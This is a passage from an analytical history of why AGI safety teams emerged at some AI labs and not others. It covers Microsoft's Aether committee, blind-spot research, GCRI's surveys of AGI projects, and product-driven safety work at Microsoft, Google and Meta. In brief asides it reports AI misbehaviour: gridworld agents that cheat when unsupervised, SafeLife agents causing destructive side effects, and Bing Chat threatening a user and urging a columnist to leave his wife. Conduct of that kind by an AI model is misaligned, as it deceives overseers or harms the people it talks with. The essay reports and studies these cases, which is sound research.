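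Horvitz's actions fit his beliefs fairly well. Someone who thinks a question is open but will probably have a reassuring answer has good reason to organise a study and less reason to hire people to prevent a disaster. His view seems to have been stable. In *A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024), written after he had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, he described himself as "cautious and concerned" about how people might use AI. The risks he listed there include biosecurity, misinformation and unreliable systems, but not machines escaping human control.

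### The Aether committee and the FATE group

Horvitz and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded the Aether committee to advise the company's leaders on AI. The name stands for "AI, ethics, and effects in engineering and research". *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website, dates the founding to 2016, the year Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay. Microsoft has also given the date as 2017. By 2020 the committee had working groups on sensitive uses, fairness, explanation, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction and engineering practice, according to Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*.

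The group on sensitive uses had the most direct influence on products. In 2017 its members proposed that any planned system should go through a special review if its use or misuse was likely to do one of three things:

- cause someone serious physical or psychological injury;
- damage a person's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, housing or a job;
- restrict human rights.

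After some of these reviews, Microsoft turned customers away or limited what they could do with its technology. Few research teams can stop a sale, so this is an advantage of a committee close to senior management. An AGI that escaped control would meet the first criterion, but the reviewers were assessing products that customers wanted to use at the time. In 2019 Microsoft moved the reviews to a new Office of Responsible AI, which left Aether to advise mainly on newer problems.

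Microsoft Research also had a group in New York known as FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. Timnit Gebru worked there before she joined Google. She and several of the group's researchers proposed datasheets, standard documents recording where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Microsoft later listed datasheets among the responsible-AI tools it had put into use, alongside software for finding unfairness and explaining a model's decisions.

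### Teaching an agent when to ask for help

Microsoft's research on blind spots, which looked at models that are confident but wrong, came closer to what the safety teams were doing. Suppose someone trains an image classifier on black dogs and on white and brown cats. It can separate the two perfectly by colour, so it may learn nothing else about them and then confidently label a white dog as a cat. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), written by three Microsoft researchers, including Horvitz, and an intern, describes a method for finding errors of this kind. The method groups images that look alike and that the model labels with similar confidence. It then asks a person to check a few images from each group, and returns more often to the groups where errors turn up.

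Two years later, *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to agents that act. Horvitz was again a co-author. The paper's example is a car that learns to drive in a simulator without ambulances. No matter how long it practices there, on a real road it can't tell a scene with an ambulance from one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over.

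They defined a *blind spot* as a situation, as the agent perceives it, where the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to the agent. A single bad result therefore proves that a blind spot exists, but no number of good results can rule one out. If an ambulance is present in 5% of the scenes that look to the car like an open road, a person who checks 20 of them at random has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing an ambulance.

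The method has four steps:

1. An expert gives feedback in one of two ways. With corrections, the expert watches the agent and stops it when it does something unacceptable. With demonstrations, the expert does the task, and the agent notes where it would have acted differently.
2. A statistical procedure estimates how often the feedback is misleading and makes a best guess about each situation. Demonstrations mislead more often, because two different actions can both be fine.
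3. A classifier learns to predict blind spots in situations that nobody has checked. This works only if blind spots go with something the agent can perceive. A car that doesn't recognise ambulances may still notice that a vehicle is unusually large.
4. When the agent is in use, it asks the expert what to do whenever the classifier considers a blind spot likely enough.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simple video games, with a program playing the part of the expert. In one game the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes, and in training it learns to fly high. In the version that represented the real world, some pipes were copper, which the agent could not perceive, and flying high near them cost it 100 points. These are the results when the expert objected only to serious mistakes:

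| When the agent asked for help | Reward | Share of the time it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never | −316.2 | 0% |
| When a model trained on corrections advised it | −125.4 | 14% |
| When a model trained on demonstrations advised it | −186.5 | 23% |
| When a model trained on reviewed demonstrations advised it | −373.5 | 5% |

With corrections, the agent made up 58% of the difference between never asking and always asking, though it asked only 14% of the time. In the last row, the expert also reviewed each point after these demonstrations where the agent would have acted differently, and marked whether its action would have been acceptable. Surprisingly, this extra information made the agent do worse than if it had never asked for help. The expert flew low from the start, where flying high was still acceptable, so the review marked those situations as safe. The agent then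 flew high without asking, because an expert who stays out of trouble provides little information about how to recognize it.

This study addresses two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", distributional shift and scalable oversight. It also takes up a question from Horvitz's 2014 memo, whether machines could recognise when they didn't know enough to act and ask people for help. But the agent in the study makes mistakes only because it lacks knowledge, and it has nothing to gain from avoiding the expert. DeepMind's gridworlds had already included an agent that might learn to cheat when its supervisor was away. People who fear AGI worry about that kind of failure at least as much as mistakes made from ignorance, and asking for help doesn't solve it because such an agent has a reason not to ask.

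### Microsoft Research and the four tests

Microsoft Research does well on three of the four tests when they are applied to the reliability of AI in general. Ece Kamar, Horvitz and others worked on reliability as part of their jobs. The work continued beyond any single project. Kamar and Horvitz published on blind spots in 2016 and 2018, the Aether committee had a standing group on reliability and safety, and Microsoft's researchers later studied the unwanted side effects of box-pushing robots and self-driving cars. Management support was stronger than at any other comparison laboratory, since the company's president had co-founded the committee.

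Microsoft Research fails the third test because it did not publish a research agenda on advanced AI. The 2009 recommendations and the 2014 memo come closest, but both are lists of questions for the whole field, and Microsoft did not assign a group to answer the ones about loss of control. Google Brain, by contrast, had an agenda but no standing group to carry it out.

### Whether shared bodies can do the work of a safety team

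The best argument for Horvitz's approach is that every developer faces the same problems. If one laboratory learns how to make AI safe but its competitors don't adopt the method, people are still in danger, so somebody has to bring the competitors together. Suleyman made a similar case in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), hoping the new body would break down barriers between the companies' AI teams. Horvitz (2024) argued that AI scientists have a duty to set up such organisations and to bring in people from other fields.

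A second argument is that researchers can learn about later failures by studying present ones. The white dog and the unseen ambulance are small examples of a general problem that a more capable system could also have. The committees also gained experience. According to the history on Horvitz's website, in 2022 experts that Aether assembled spent weeks to months studying GPT-4 before its release and advised Microsoft's product teams on its risks. A company that set up a committee only once AGI looked close would have had less practice at this.

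The main objection is that committees seldom produce a research agenda. Neither the 2009 panel nor Stanford's first panel produced one on AGI safety. But in 2016, six researchers with no official mandate wrote an agenda that safety teams followed for years. Committees need broad agreement, so they tend to avoid topics that any member finds strange, and in the early 2010s most AI researchers still found AGI safety strange.

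Shared bodies may also have little influence on the companies that pay for them. Access Now, a human rights organisation, left the Partnership in 2020 after about a year, and wrote in its resignation letter that it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. Access Now wanted bans on some technologies, such as facial recognition that allows mass surveillance, so it was likely to be disappointed by a body that included the companies selling them. Its complaint is still hard to dismiss, because the Partnership had companies as members largely to influence them.

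The Partnership could answer the first objection by pointing to its own research. In December 2019 it released SafeLife, a set of game levels that test whether an agent can complete a task without needless damage. Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* describes agents that earn points by building or removing patterns on a grid, where other patterns may grow or die by themselves. Without a penalty for side effects, the agents wrecked much of the grid. The researchers then penalised them for every cell that differed from its starting state. When nothing else on the grid was moving, the penalty led an agent that removed patterns to do less damage, but an agent that built them avoided changes so much that it didn't finish its task. On a grid where patterns grew by themselves, an agent destroyed the source of the growth to keep the grid as it had been. Amodei and colleagues had predicted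 in 2016 that a simple penalty on change would make a robot resist changes it had not caused.

SafeLife shows that a shared body can do technical safety research. But the Partnership did this by having researchers work on a specific problem, much as a safety team would, and the problem came from an agenda others had written three years earlier.

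## Was it fear of AGI or the aim of building it?

DeepMind and OpenAI both had worried founders, and both set out to build AGI. Either fact could explain their safety teams. People who expect to build an AGI will eventually have to control it, so even if they think a disaster is unlikely, they have a practical reason to study the problem that people who rank search results or translate web pages lack. The leading companies still combine this aim with safety research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have building AGI as a stated goal, according to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development published by the three companies between January 2022 and July 2024.

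Fear of AGI can lead people to try to build it. Altman and Musk wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, so OpenAI's aim was partly a response to its founders' fears. If that aim then led to a safety team, fear was also a cause of the team, and comparing only laboratories with the same aim would miss part of fear's effect. The aim could also lead to fear, because people who spend years trying to build AGI have to take the idea seriously and may start to worry as a result. The most useful cases are therefore laboratories whose leaders had either the fear or the aim, but not both.

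### Two surveys of AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has twice tried to list every project in the world working towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45. In 2020, McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum repeated the survey with a wider search and found 72.

For both surveys, the researchers went through the field's journal and conference proceedings, earlier reviews, and keyword searches on the web. In 2020 they added Crunchbase, a directory of companies, and GitHub, a code-sharing site, along with suggestions from readers of the first survey. They included a project if it had shown any sign of public activity between 2018 and 2020. They searched mainly in English, and they left out groups that did only deep learning unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI.

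This list is useful here because projects qualified for it by their aim, whatever they thought about safety. GCRI then gave each project one of four safety ratings:

- *Active* projects have dedicated efforts to address AGI safety.
- *Moderate* projects acknowledge the issue but have no dedicated efforts.
- *Dismissive* projects argue that concerns about AGI safety are wrong or misguided.
- *Unspecified* projects have published too little for a judgement.

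The results table has two columns for 2017 because the wider search found 25 projects from that year that Baum had missed. GCRI applied its 2020 rules to all three groups.

| Rating | 2020 | 2017, after the wider search | 2017, Baum's original list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 18 (25%) | 16 (23%) | 13 (29%) |
| Moderate | 12 (17%) | 11 (16%) | 4 (9%) |
| Dismissive | 4 (6%) | 4 (6%) | 2 (4%) |
| Unspecified | 38 (53%) | 39 (56%) | 26 (58%) |
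| Total | 72 | 70 | 45 |

Only a quarter of these projects are active on safety. If the aim of building AGI were enough to produce safety work, most of them should be. Some of the projects listed as unspecified may have worked on safety without publishing anything, but even if a third of them did, fewer than half of all the projects would have had dedicated safety efforts.

### How far to trust the ratings

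GCRI covered four of the five laboratories, in whole or in part:

| Laboratory | What GCRI rated | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | The company | Active | Its work with OpenAI on long-term safety |
| OpenAI | The organisation | Active | Safe AGI as its mission, and its work with DeepMind |
| FAIR | The CommAI project | Moderate | Facebook's membership of the Partnership on AI |
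| Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research AI, a group announced in 2017 | Unspecified | Safety work on aircraft only |
| Google Brain | Nothing | None | Left out as not focused enough on AGI |

Several of these ratings rest on little evidence, which weakens their apparently close fit with the founder-belief account. GCRI found no direct safety work at CommAI and rated it moderate because Facebook had helped to found the Partnership on AI, which expresses concern about safety. Microsoft was also a founding member, so by the same reasoning Microsoft Research AI should be moderate too. GCRI did cite Microsoft's membership when it gave that rating to Maluuba, a Montreal company that Microsoft had bought. Yet it left the safety rating for Microsoft Research AI unspecified, even though the group's head, Horvitz, had organised the 2009 panel and co-chaired the Partnership. The difference between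 that and FAIR's moderate rating is probably not meaningful.

The active rating can be just as generous. Cyc is a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common-sense knowledge. GCRI counts it as active because the website of a business partner, Lucid, advertises that the software gives reasons for and against each conclusion. That feature is useful but has little to do with controlling an AGI, and in the terms used here it is responsible-AI work at most. GCRI also rates a small company called Cognitive Science & Solutions as active because of a slogan about explainable and reliable AI.

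GCRI also missed some safety work. It rated AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent, "unspecified". But Hutter had co-written the 2018 review of AGI safety research with Everitt and others, and the review describes extensions of AIXI to goal alignment and self-modifying agents. Hutter's group was clearly working on AGI safety, though GCRI may not have looked where that work appeared.

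Leaving out Google Brain matters more for the comparison. GCRI acknowledged that Brain's researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI, but considered most of their research to be ordinary machine learning. This is fair, but it means the survey excludes a laboratory that produced an important safety agenda without aiming at AGI. Everitt and colleagues made this gap harder to notice by naming each agenda after its first author's employer. Amodei had moved to OpenAI by 2018, so the agenda that Brain's researchers had led appears as OpenAI's. Someone relying only on these two sources would conclude that safety research came almost entirely from people who were building AGI or worried about it.

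An active rating therefore does not mean that a project had a safety team. GCRI mentions a dedicated team at only one of the 18 projects rated active, GoodAI, a company in Prague. DeepMind and OpenAI also had teams, making three known teams among 72 projects, or about 4%. There may have been a few others, but it seems that most people trying to build AGI did not set up a team to make it safe.

### Aiming at AGI without fearing it

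GCRI rated four projects dismissive in 2020. Jeffrey Hawkins, who leads the brain-inspired HTM project at the company Numenta, wrote, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." Suzanne Gildert, a co-founder of the Canadian robotics company Sanctuary AI, did not see AGI as a threat either. Eray Özkural, who runs a small Turkish project called Omega, called the idea of AGI risk "comical". The Australian group Cerenaut Research thought that groups worried about runaway machines might do harm by distracting the public from damage AI was already causing. Zador and LeCun made a similar argument in 2019.

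None of the four had dedicated safety efforts, but this is true by definition, because GCRI counts any project with such efforts as active, whatever its leaders say. A fairer test starts with everyone who dismissed the danger and looks at what they did. GCRI's entries include at least two more such people. The founder of Monad, an American company, thought nobody would need to worry about safety if they built AGI properly, and GCRI rated the company moderate. Richard Loosemore, who leads the company Susaro, called the doomsday scenarios logically incoherent, but Susaro promised a design that would make its systems "virtually impossible" to turn unfriendly, and GCRI rated it active.

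So one of the six dismissive leaders had something that could count as a safety effort. Susaro's position is much like LeCun's, that safety is part of good design and doesn't need a separate team. Two other active projects look similar. Researchers on the Icelandic project AERA argued that certain design principles would make safety easy to achieve, and the company New Sapience advertised its "fully deterministic" approach as safer than its competitors' methods. People can work on safety because they are confident in their own design, without fearing what it might do.

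These six cases are weaker evidence than they look because the projects were small. GCRI estimated that five of them had about 15 full-time staff or fewer and that the sixth, Sanctuary AI, had roughly 15 to 30. In mid-2017 OpenAI had two safety researchers among about 55 staff. At that ratio, a 15-person company would have about half a safety researcher, so it would probably have no safety team even if its founder feared AGI. The same problem applies to most of the survey, since 53 of the 72 projects were in GCRI's two smallest size groups.

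Only six projects had more than about 30 people working on AGI:

| Project | Based in | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | London | Active |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | Active |
| Vicarious | San Francisco | Active |
| Microsoft Research AI | Redmond | Unspecified |
| Blue Brain | Lausanne | Unspecified |
| Human Brain Project | Lausanne | Unspecified |

Half of these were active, compared with about 23% of the smaller projects (15 of 66), so size probably explains part of the difference between DeepMind and the average AGI project, but it doesn't explain all of it. The European Commission had committed about $1 billion to the Human Brain Project, as much as OpenAI's backers had pledged, and GCRI found no engagement with AGI safety there. GCRI included the two Lausanne projects because a complete simulation of a brain would be a kind of AGI, but the researchers mostly wrote about neuroscience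 and medicine, and they may never have thought they were building anything that needed controlling.

Vicarious is the closest match to DeepMind. It also began in 2010 as an independent company, wanted to reach AGI, and raised tens of millions of dollars from prominent investors. GCRI's active rating rests on a page of principles in which the company promised high standards of industrial safety and said it would address safety issues as it developed its products. GCRI cites no safety team or research agenda. So despite its similarities to DeepMind, Vicarious treated safety mainly as a matter of making reliable robots. Without good evidence of what its founders feared, we can conclude only that aiming to build AGI was not enough to produce an early safety team.

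GoodAI is the most awkward case for the founder-belief account. Marek Rosa, who had made his money in computer games, wanted to develop safe AGI "as fast as possible", and the company reported a safety team under Marek Havrda. GCRI does not record whether Rosa expected a catastrophe, though GoodAI also studied how to prevent a dangerous race to build AGI, which suggests some worry. GoodAI is a third laboratory with a worried founder and a safety team if he did expect one; otherwise, it shows that a company trying to build AGI can set up a safety team without much fear of AGI. Rosa commented on a draft of GCRI's survey, so its description of GoodAI may be fuller than most.

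FAIR is still the best example of a laboratory that aimed to build AGI without fearing it. It had far more researchers than Numenta or Sanctuary AI, a rich parent company and the declared goal of human-level intelligence, and both LeCun and Zuckerberg dismissed the danger. GoodAI even used FAIR's CommAI platform in a public competition on general AI. Yet FAIR had no known AGI safety team. One large laboratory and a handful of small ones is not much evidence, but all of it suggests that aiming to build AGI was not enough to make a laboratory form a safety team.

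### Fearing AGI without aiming to build it

GCRI excluded two well-known organisations because they studied how to make AGI safe and were not trying to build it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute does mathematical research intended to ensure that machines more intelligent than people have good effects. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley, aims to redirect AI research towards systems that are provably beneficial. Both have produced a good deal of AGI safety research, so people can work on the dangers of AGI without trying to build it.

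But these organisations exist to do safety research, so they are weak evidence of what happens inside a company with other business. A better test would be an AI company that had no plan to build AGI but whose leader feared it. Tesla in the 2010s comes close. Musk ran it throughout the years when he was warning about AGI, and it employed many engineers to develop self-driving software, but there is no public sign that it had an AGI safety team. This makes sense, because a carmaker has no AGI to control, and Musk had OpenAI for that purpose. Gates's Microsoft is a weaker case of the same kind.

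The clearest cases fall into four groups:

| | Aimed to build AGI | Did not aim to build AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders feared it | DeepMind and OpenAI (safety teams) | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (nothing but safety research); Tesla (no known team) |
| Leaders did not fear it | FAIR, Numenta and Sanctuary AI (no known teams) | Google Brain (an agenda but no team) |

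Microsoft Research does not fit well anywhere in this table, because Horvitz was only partly worried and the lab had no group devoted to more general AI until 2017.

Among companies, then, the known teams appeared where leaders both aimed to build AGI and feared it, with GoodAI as a possible exception. Perhaps the aim makes AGI safety relevant to a company's business, and the fear makes it urgent enough to pay for before AGI exists. If so, both were needed, and it is a mistake to ask which one caused the teams. But this theory is fitted to very few cases, and the lower left cell depends heavily on FAIR.

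### How much five laboratories can prove

A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence from the original five laboratories is. Suppose that two of them have safety teams and that beliefs have nothing to do with it, so that any two laboratories are equally likely to be the ones. There are

(5 × 4) / 2 = 10

possible pairs. Only one of these consists of the two laboratories with worried founders, so the chance of this match is 1 in 10.

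The result depends on how strictly one defines a team. Google Brain had a published agenda and a group that studied robustness, which a generous judge might count as a team. Three of the five laboratories would then have teams. There are ten ways to choose three laboratories from five, and three of them include both worried laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, so a random choice would include both 3 times in 10.

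These figures give the chance of seeing a match at least this good if beliefs made no difference, not the probability that the founder-belief account is wrong. Researchers in many fields want that chance to be below 1 in 20 before they take a pattern seriously, and no pattern among five laboratories could reach that level. Adding two more laboratories with unworried leaders and no team would just reach it, at 1 in 21, because there are 21 ways to choose two laboratories from seven.

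The same method can be applied to the aim. DeepMind, OpenAI and FAIR all wanted to build human-level AI. If safety teams were unrelated to this aim, the chance that both would be at these three labs would again be 3 in 10, because three of the ten possible pairs of labs come from this group. The chance was 1 in 10 for fear, so the five cases favour fear over the aim. The whole difference comes from FAIR. If FAIR turned out to have had a safety team, the two figures would swap and the cases would favour the aim.

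Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, for two reasons. The first is that the calculation assumes somebody chose the five laboratories without knowing their leaders' beliefs or the outcomes. But DeepMind and OpenAI are in the comparison because they had well-known safety teams, and the other three are there largely because they were strong laboratories whose leaders worried less. Choosing cases this way makes a match between beliefs and outcomes likely.

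It would be better to choose laboratories by a rule fixed in advance, such as including every AI laboratory with at least 50 researchers in 2015, and then record the beliefs and teams at each. GCRI's list comes closest to this, since its researchers did not select projects by their safety record. If two projects were drawn at random from the 72, the chance that both would be active is 18/72 × 17/71, or about 6%. This suggests that DeepMind and OpenAI differed from the typical AGI project in something besides their aim. But among the six largest projects, three of which were active, the chance rises to 3/6 × 2/5, or 20%. Much of the apparent contrast may therefore be a difference between large and small laboratories.

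The second reason is that the laboratories influenced one another. OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, and the two safety teams wrote papers together. GCRI's ratings have the same problem, since the active ratings for DeepMind and OpenAI both cite the backflip experiment, a joint project. Everitt and colleagues also found that the agendas they credited to the two laboratories both included side effects, reward gaming, safe exploration and distributional shift.

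If DeepMind and OpenAI count as one case, because the worried people at both belonged to a single circle, then one of four cases has a team, and the probability that it would be the worried one by chance is 1 in 4. If Google Brain also counts as having a team, two of the four cases have one, and the probability that the worried case would be among them by chance is 1 in 2. Treating DeepMind and OpenAI as one case is probably too harsh, because OpenAI's staff had to make their own decision to hire safety researchers, so the two likely count as something between one case and two. The unworried laboratories were not fully independent either, because Google owned both DeepMind and Google Brain and may have had less need of a team at one when it had a team at the other.

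The numbers therefore only slightly support the founder-belief account. Most of the evidence for it has to come from each laboratory's history, such as Legg's part in hiring. With five cases, that kind of evidence is much more useful than statistics.

### Independence, age and personal ties

DeepMind and OpenAI began as independent organisations, while the comparison laboratories began inside large companies. An independent founder can hire safety researchers without asking anyone, but the head of a corporate division has to justify the posts to people who care about products. GCRI's survey seems at first to support this. Of the six projects it found at publicly traded companies, only DeepMind was active on safety. The other five were CommAI, Microsoft Research AI, Uber AI Labs, and the research groups of Baidu and Tencent.

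However, private companies did hardly any better. Eight of the 36 projects based only at private companies were active, or 22%, compared with 17% for the six. Baum had reported in 2017 that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety. By 2020 this was true only if moderate projects were counted too. Of the purely corporate projects, 45% were active or moderate, compared with 38% of the purely academic ones, but only 21% were active, compared with 31% of the academic ones. With so many doubtful ratings, none of these differences is large enough to rely on.

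DeepMind's history is also a problem for this explanation. Google had owned the company for two years by the time of its first dated safety paper and its known safety hires, so belonging to a large corporation did not prevent a safety team. Starting out independent could still matter, because habits and staff survive a sale, but two other companies that started independently weaken that argument. Microsoft bought Maluuba, whose goal was also AGI, and absorbed it into its research group. Uber bought Geometric Intelligence, which Gary Marcus and others had founded on Marcus's ideas about AGI, turned it into Uber AI Labs and closed it in 2020. GCRI found no dedicated AGI safety work at either.

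Independence may itself have been partly a result of fear. OpenAI's founders chose a non-profit because they did not want a company's interests to determine what happened to AGI, and DeepMind's founders made oversight a condition of their sale. If fear led founders to choose these structures, independence can't count as a cause fully separate from fear.

Age does not explain why Google Brain and FAIR didn't form AGI safety teams. Google Brain began in 2011 and FAIR in 2013, both after DeepMind and before OpenAI. Age could explain why Microsoft Research, founded in 1991, didn't form one, since a young laboratory has fewer fixed habits and might adopt a strange new subject more readily.

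Personal ties are harder to rule out. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI knew people who were already working on AI risk, or had read their books, and both laboratories hired from that circle. Legg's contacts also helped with recruitment. He had written a formal definition of intelligence with Hutter in 2007. Hutter's colleague Everitt later co-wrote DeepMind's safety papers, and by 2020 Hutter was on leave at DeepMind. Starting a team is much easier for a founder who already knows the few researchers in the field.

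Personal ties could also have produced the fear. If friends persuaded a founder that AGI was dangerous and the founder then hired a team, the ties are an earlier step in the founder-belief account. They are a rival explanation only if they would have led to a team even if the founder had not been worried, for example because a safety researcher asked a friend for a job.

Several people had ties to AI safety researchers but did not share their fear of AGI. LeCun went to the Asilomar conference, debated Russell in public and was not persuaded. Dean helped with a paper Christiano co-wrote and still thought the apocalypse was made up. A more striking example from GCRI's list is AIBrain, a small company that wants to build human-like AI. Its chief scientist was Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 work Everitt and colleagues cite for instrumental convergence, the idea that Russell and LeCun debated. GCRI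 found no safety work by Omohundro for AIBrain. The company may just have been too small, but if knowing the right people were enough, a company with one of the field's pioneers as its chief scientist should have been among the first to have a safety programme.

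## Did commercial products bring safety teams?

The first AGI safety teams appeared at the two laboratories with the least to sell, which the commercial-demand account does not easily explain. The account fits the period after 2020 better, when companies began to sell language models. This section therefore compares the five laboratories before that change, then looks at what Google, Microsoft and Meta (Facebook's name since 2021) did once they had their own chatbots.

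### Closeness to products from 2013 to 2019

| Laboratory, from most to least exposed | Where products used its work | AGI safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | Search, advertising, Translate, Photos | None known |
| Microsoft Research | Almost every Microsoft product | None known |
| FAIR | Text classification and detection of objectionable content on Facebook | None known |
| DeepMind | Google Assistant's voice, among a few uses inside Google | By late 2016 |
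| OpenAI | None | By July 2017 |

The order of the top three is debatable. Google Brain ranks first because Google started it to find uses for modern AI in its products. Microsoft Research had older ties to products, but many of its researchers worked in fields far from any product. The order doesn't affect the result, because none of the three had a safety team.

Google Brain, Facebook AI Research and Microsoft Research worked close to huge products for years without forming an AGI safety team, while OpenAI formed one when it had nothing to sell. Product exposure was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary, which counts against commercial demand as the origin of these teams. The comparison ends before there were chatbots to sell, so it doesn't show whether demand later made safety research grow.

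The same table weakens the founder-belief account a little. The two laboratories with worried founders were also the two furthest from products, so distance from products fits the pattern as well as the founders' worry does. Perhaps people with no product to ship have more time for research that doesn't make money. But the academic projects in GCRI's survey of AGI projects mostly had no products either, and none of the three known safety teams was at an academic project. Distance from products may have made a safety team easier to fund, but it can't have been enough to produce one.

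### The best reply for commercial demand

A defender of the commercial-demand account can argue that the products of the 2010s did create demand for a different kind of safety work. A news feed full of abuse drives users away, and an advertising system that shows housing ads only to some races exposes the company to lawsuits. The companies paid for research on these problems. FAIR studied offensive language, Microsoft had its fairness group in New York, and Google had its Ethical AI team.

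Commercial products paid for much of the safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts AI safety articles under a broad definition. For 2019 to 2024 it lists 326 with an author from Microsoft, 241 from IBM, 194 from Amazon and 124 from Meta. Robert Bosch, best known for car parts and power tools, has 93. Fear of AGI is unlikely to explain Bosch's interest, but the company sells parts for self-driving cars and so has an obvious reason to study reliability.

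According to this reply, demand for alignment methods, which get a system to do what people intend, arose only with general chatbots, because clicks measured the success of older products well enough. No simple count distinguishes a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, so developers face the same problem as in the backflip experiment.

OpenAI's history supports the reply. GPT-3, the language model it began to sell in 2020, was good at continuing a text but often ignored instructions. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), trained on human preferences, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This training method came from safety research, and it had done more for customers than making the model a hundred times larger. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*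 (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also credits applied alignment research with helping to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent.

Commercial products are a good explanation for why companies adopted the methods after 2020, but they don't explain the first teams, which had existed for several years by then and had developed the central method.

### Microsoft's chatbot Tay

Microsoft had released a general chatbot to the public much earlier. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reports that the company's research arm and its Bing unit launched Tay in March 2016. Tay chatted with young Americans on Twitter and was supposed to learn from them. Some users got it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Within two days of the launch, Peter Lee, the head of research, had apologised. He blamed a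 coordinated attack and admitted that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

Microsoft founded the Aether committee around the same time, though nothing published shows that Tay was the reason. Its next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion, and in 2018 the company issued guidelines for developers of conversational AI. Tay also influenced researchers elsewhere, including those at FAIR who built the filter for offensive messages. All of this was responsible-AI work, and Microsoft did not respond to Tay by forming a group to study how advanced AI might act against its makers' intentions.

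Tay is only a moderately good test of the commercial-demand account. It was the right kind of product, but it earned no money, so Microsoft could shut it down and lose little beyond some reputation. Researchers also had no proven way to train a chatbot on human preferences in 2016. Still, Tay's failure was public and embarrassing, and Microsoft treated it as an abuse problem that filters and better rules could fix.

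### Google's LaMDA

Google trained its conversational model LaMDA for safety before it had a public chatbot. *LaMDA* (2022) appeared more than a year before the company opened its chatbot Bard, which first ran on a version of the model. The training had three steps:

1. Crowdworkers held conversations with the model. Some were natural, some were about sensitive subjects, and in others the workers deliberately tried to provoke bad answers.
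2. Three crowdworkers in the United States judged each response against a list of safety objectives, such as avoiding violent content and unfair bias. Four specialists in fairness, user experience and machine learning also judged 100 conversations, as a check on the workers.
3. The researchers trained the model to predict these judgements. When someone sent it a message, it produced several possible answers, discarded those it predicted were unsafe and chose the best of the rest.

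Google had a commercial reason to pay for safety work on LaMDA. Making the model larger improved the quality of its conversation but did much less for its safety, so the company couldn't rely on scale alone to make it fit for the public.

LaMDA's safety method came at least as much from responsible-AI work as from the AGI safety teams. Crowdworkers marked LaMDA's answers as safe or unsafe, and the model learned to filter its own output, much as FAIR's classifier had learned to filter messages in 2019. The backflipping robot had instead learned by trial and error from people's choices between two options. Chatbots created demand for safety research, but companies could meet part of it with methods they already had.

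### Microsoft's response to Bing Chat

Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023, using a model from OpenAI. Willison (2023) wrote in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* that it soon "started behaving extremely strangely". It told one user that it would not harm them unless they harmed it first. In a conversation of about two hours, it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

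Microsoft responded publicly within days with *The new Bing & Edge*, which describes a test with people in more than 169 countries. Neowin's *71% users upvoted AI-powered responses by the new Bing* reports that the company found conversations of 15 or more questions could lead to answers that were unhelpful or not "in line with our designed tone". Microsoft planned to add a button to restart the conversation, give users more control over the chatbot's tone, and supply four times as much source material for questions that needed precise facts. Two days later it limited conversations to five exchanges, though it later relaxed this limit.

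Limiting the length of a conversation prevents most of the strange behaviour even if nobody understands the cause, so it was a sensible decision for a company with a live product. A safety team would have wanted to know why a model trained to be helpful became hostile after an hour of talk, because a more capable model might do the same where nobody can limit the conversation. Companies responding to product demand fund whatever stops the problem, which may or may not include finding an explanation.

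In May, Microsoft (2023) argued that releasing Bing early and learning from real use had been critical to its success. LeCun had made a similar argument about aircraft and cars. This approach worked for Bing, where the mistakes harmed few people and engineers could correct them in a week. But even though Aether's experts had already studied GPT-4, the model behind Bing Chat, Microsoft still had to learn about the problems with long conversations from its users.

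### How Meta trained Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, is the clearest case of a product company making large-scale use of the safety teams' method of training models on human preferences. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than a million human comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 experiment used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

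Meta used the comparisons to train two reward models instead of one, because the most helpful answer to a question about explosives may not be the safest. One model scored helpfulness and the other scored safety from 0 to 1. The chatbot then trained to get a high combined score *R*, which worked like this:

- *R* was the safety score if the prompt was one that Meta had marked as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15.
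- *R* was the helpfulness score in all other cases.

So an answer had to be reasonably safe before its helpfulness counted. In a test of the 0.15 threshold, 89% of the answers below it were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. Marking risky prompts in advance gave some protection against those above it.

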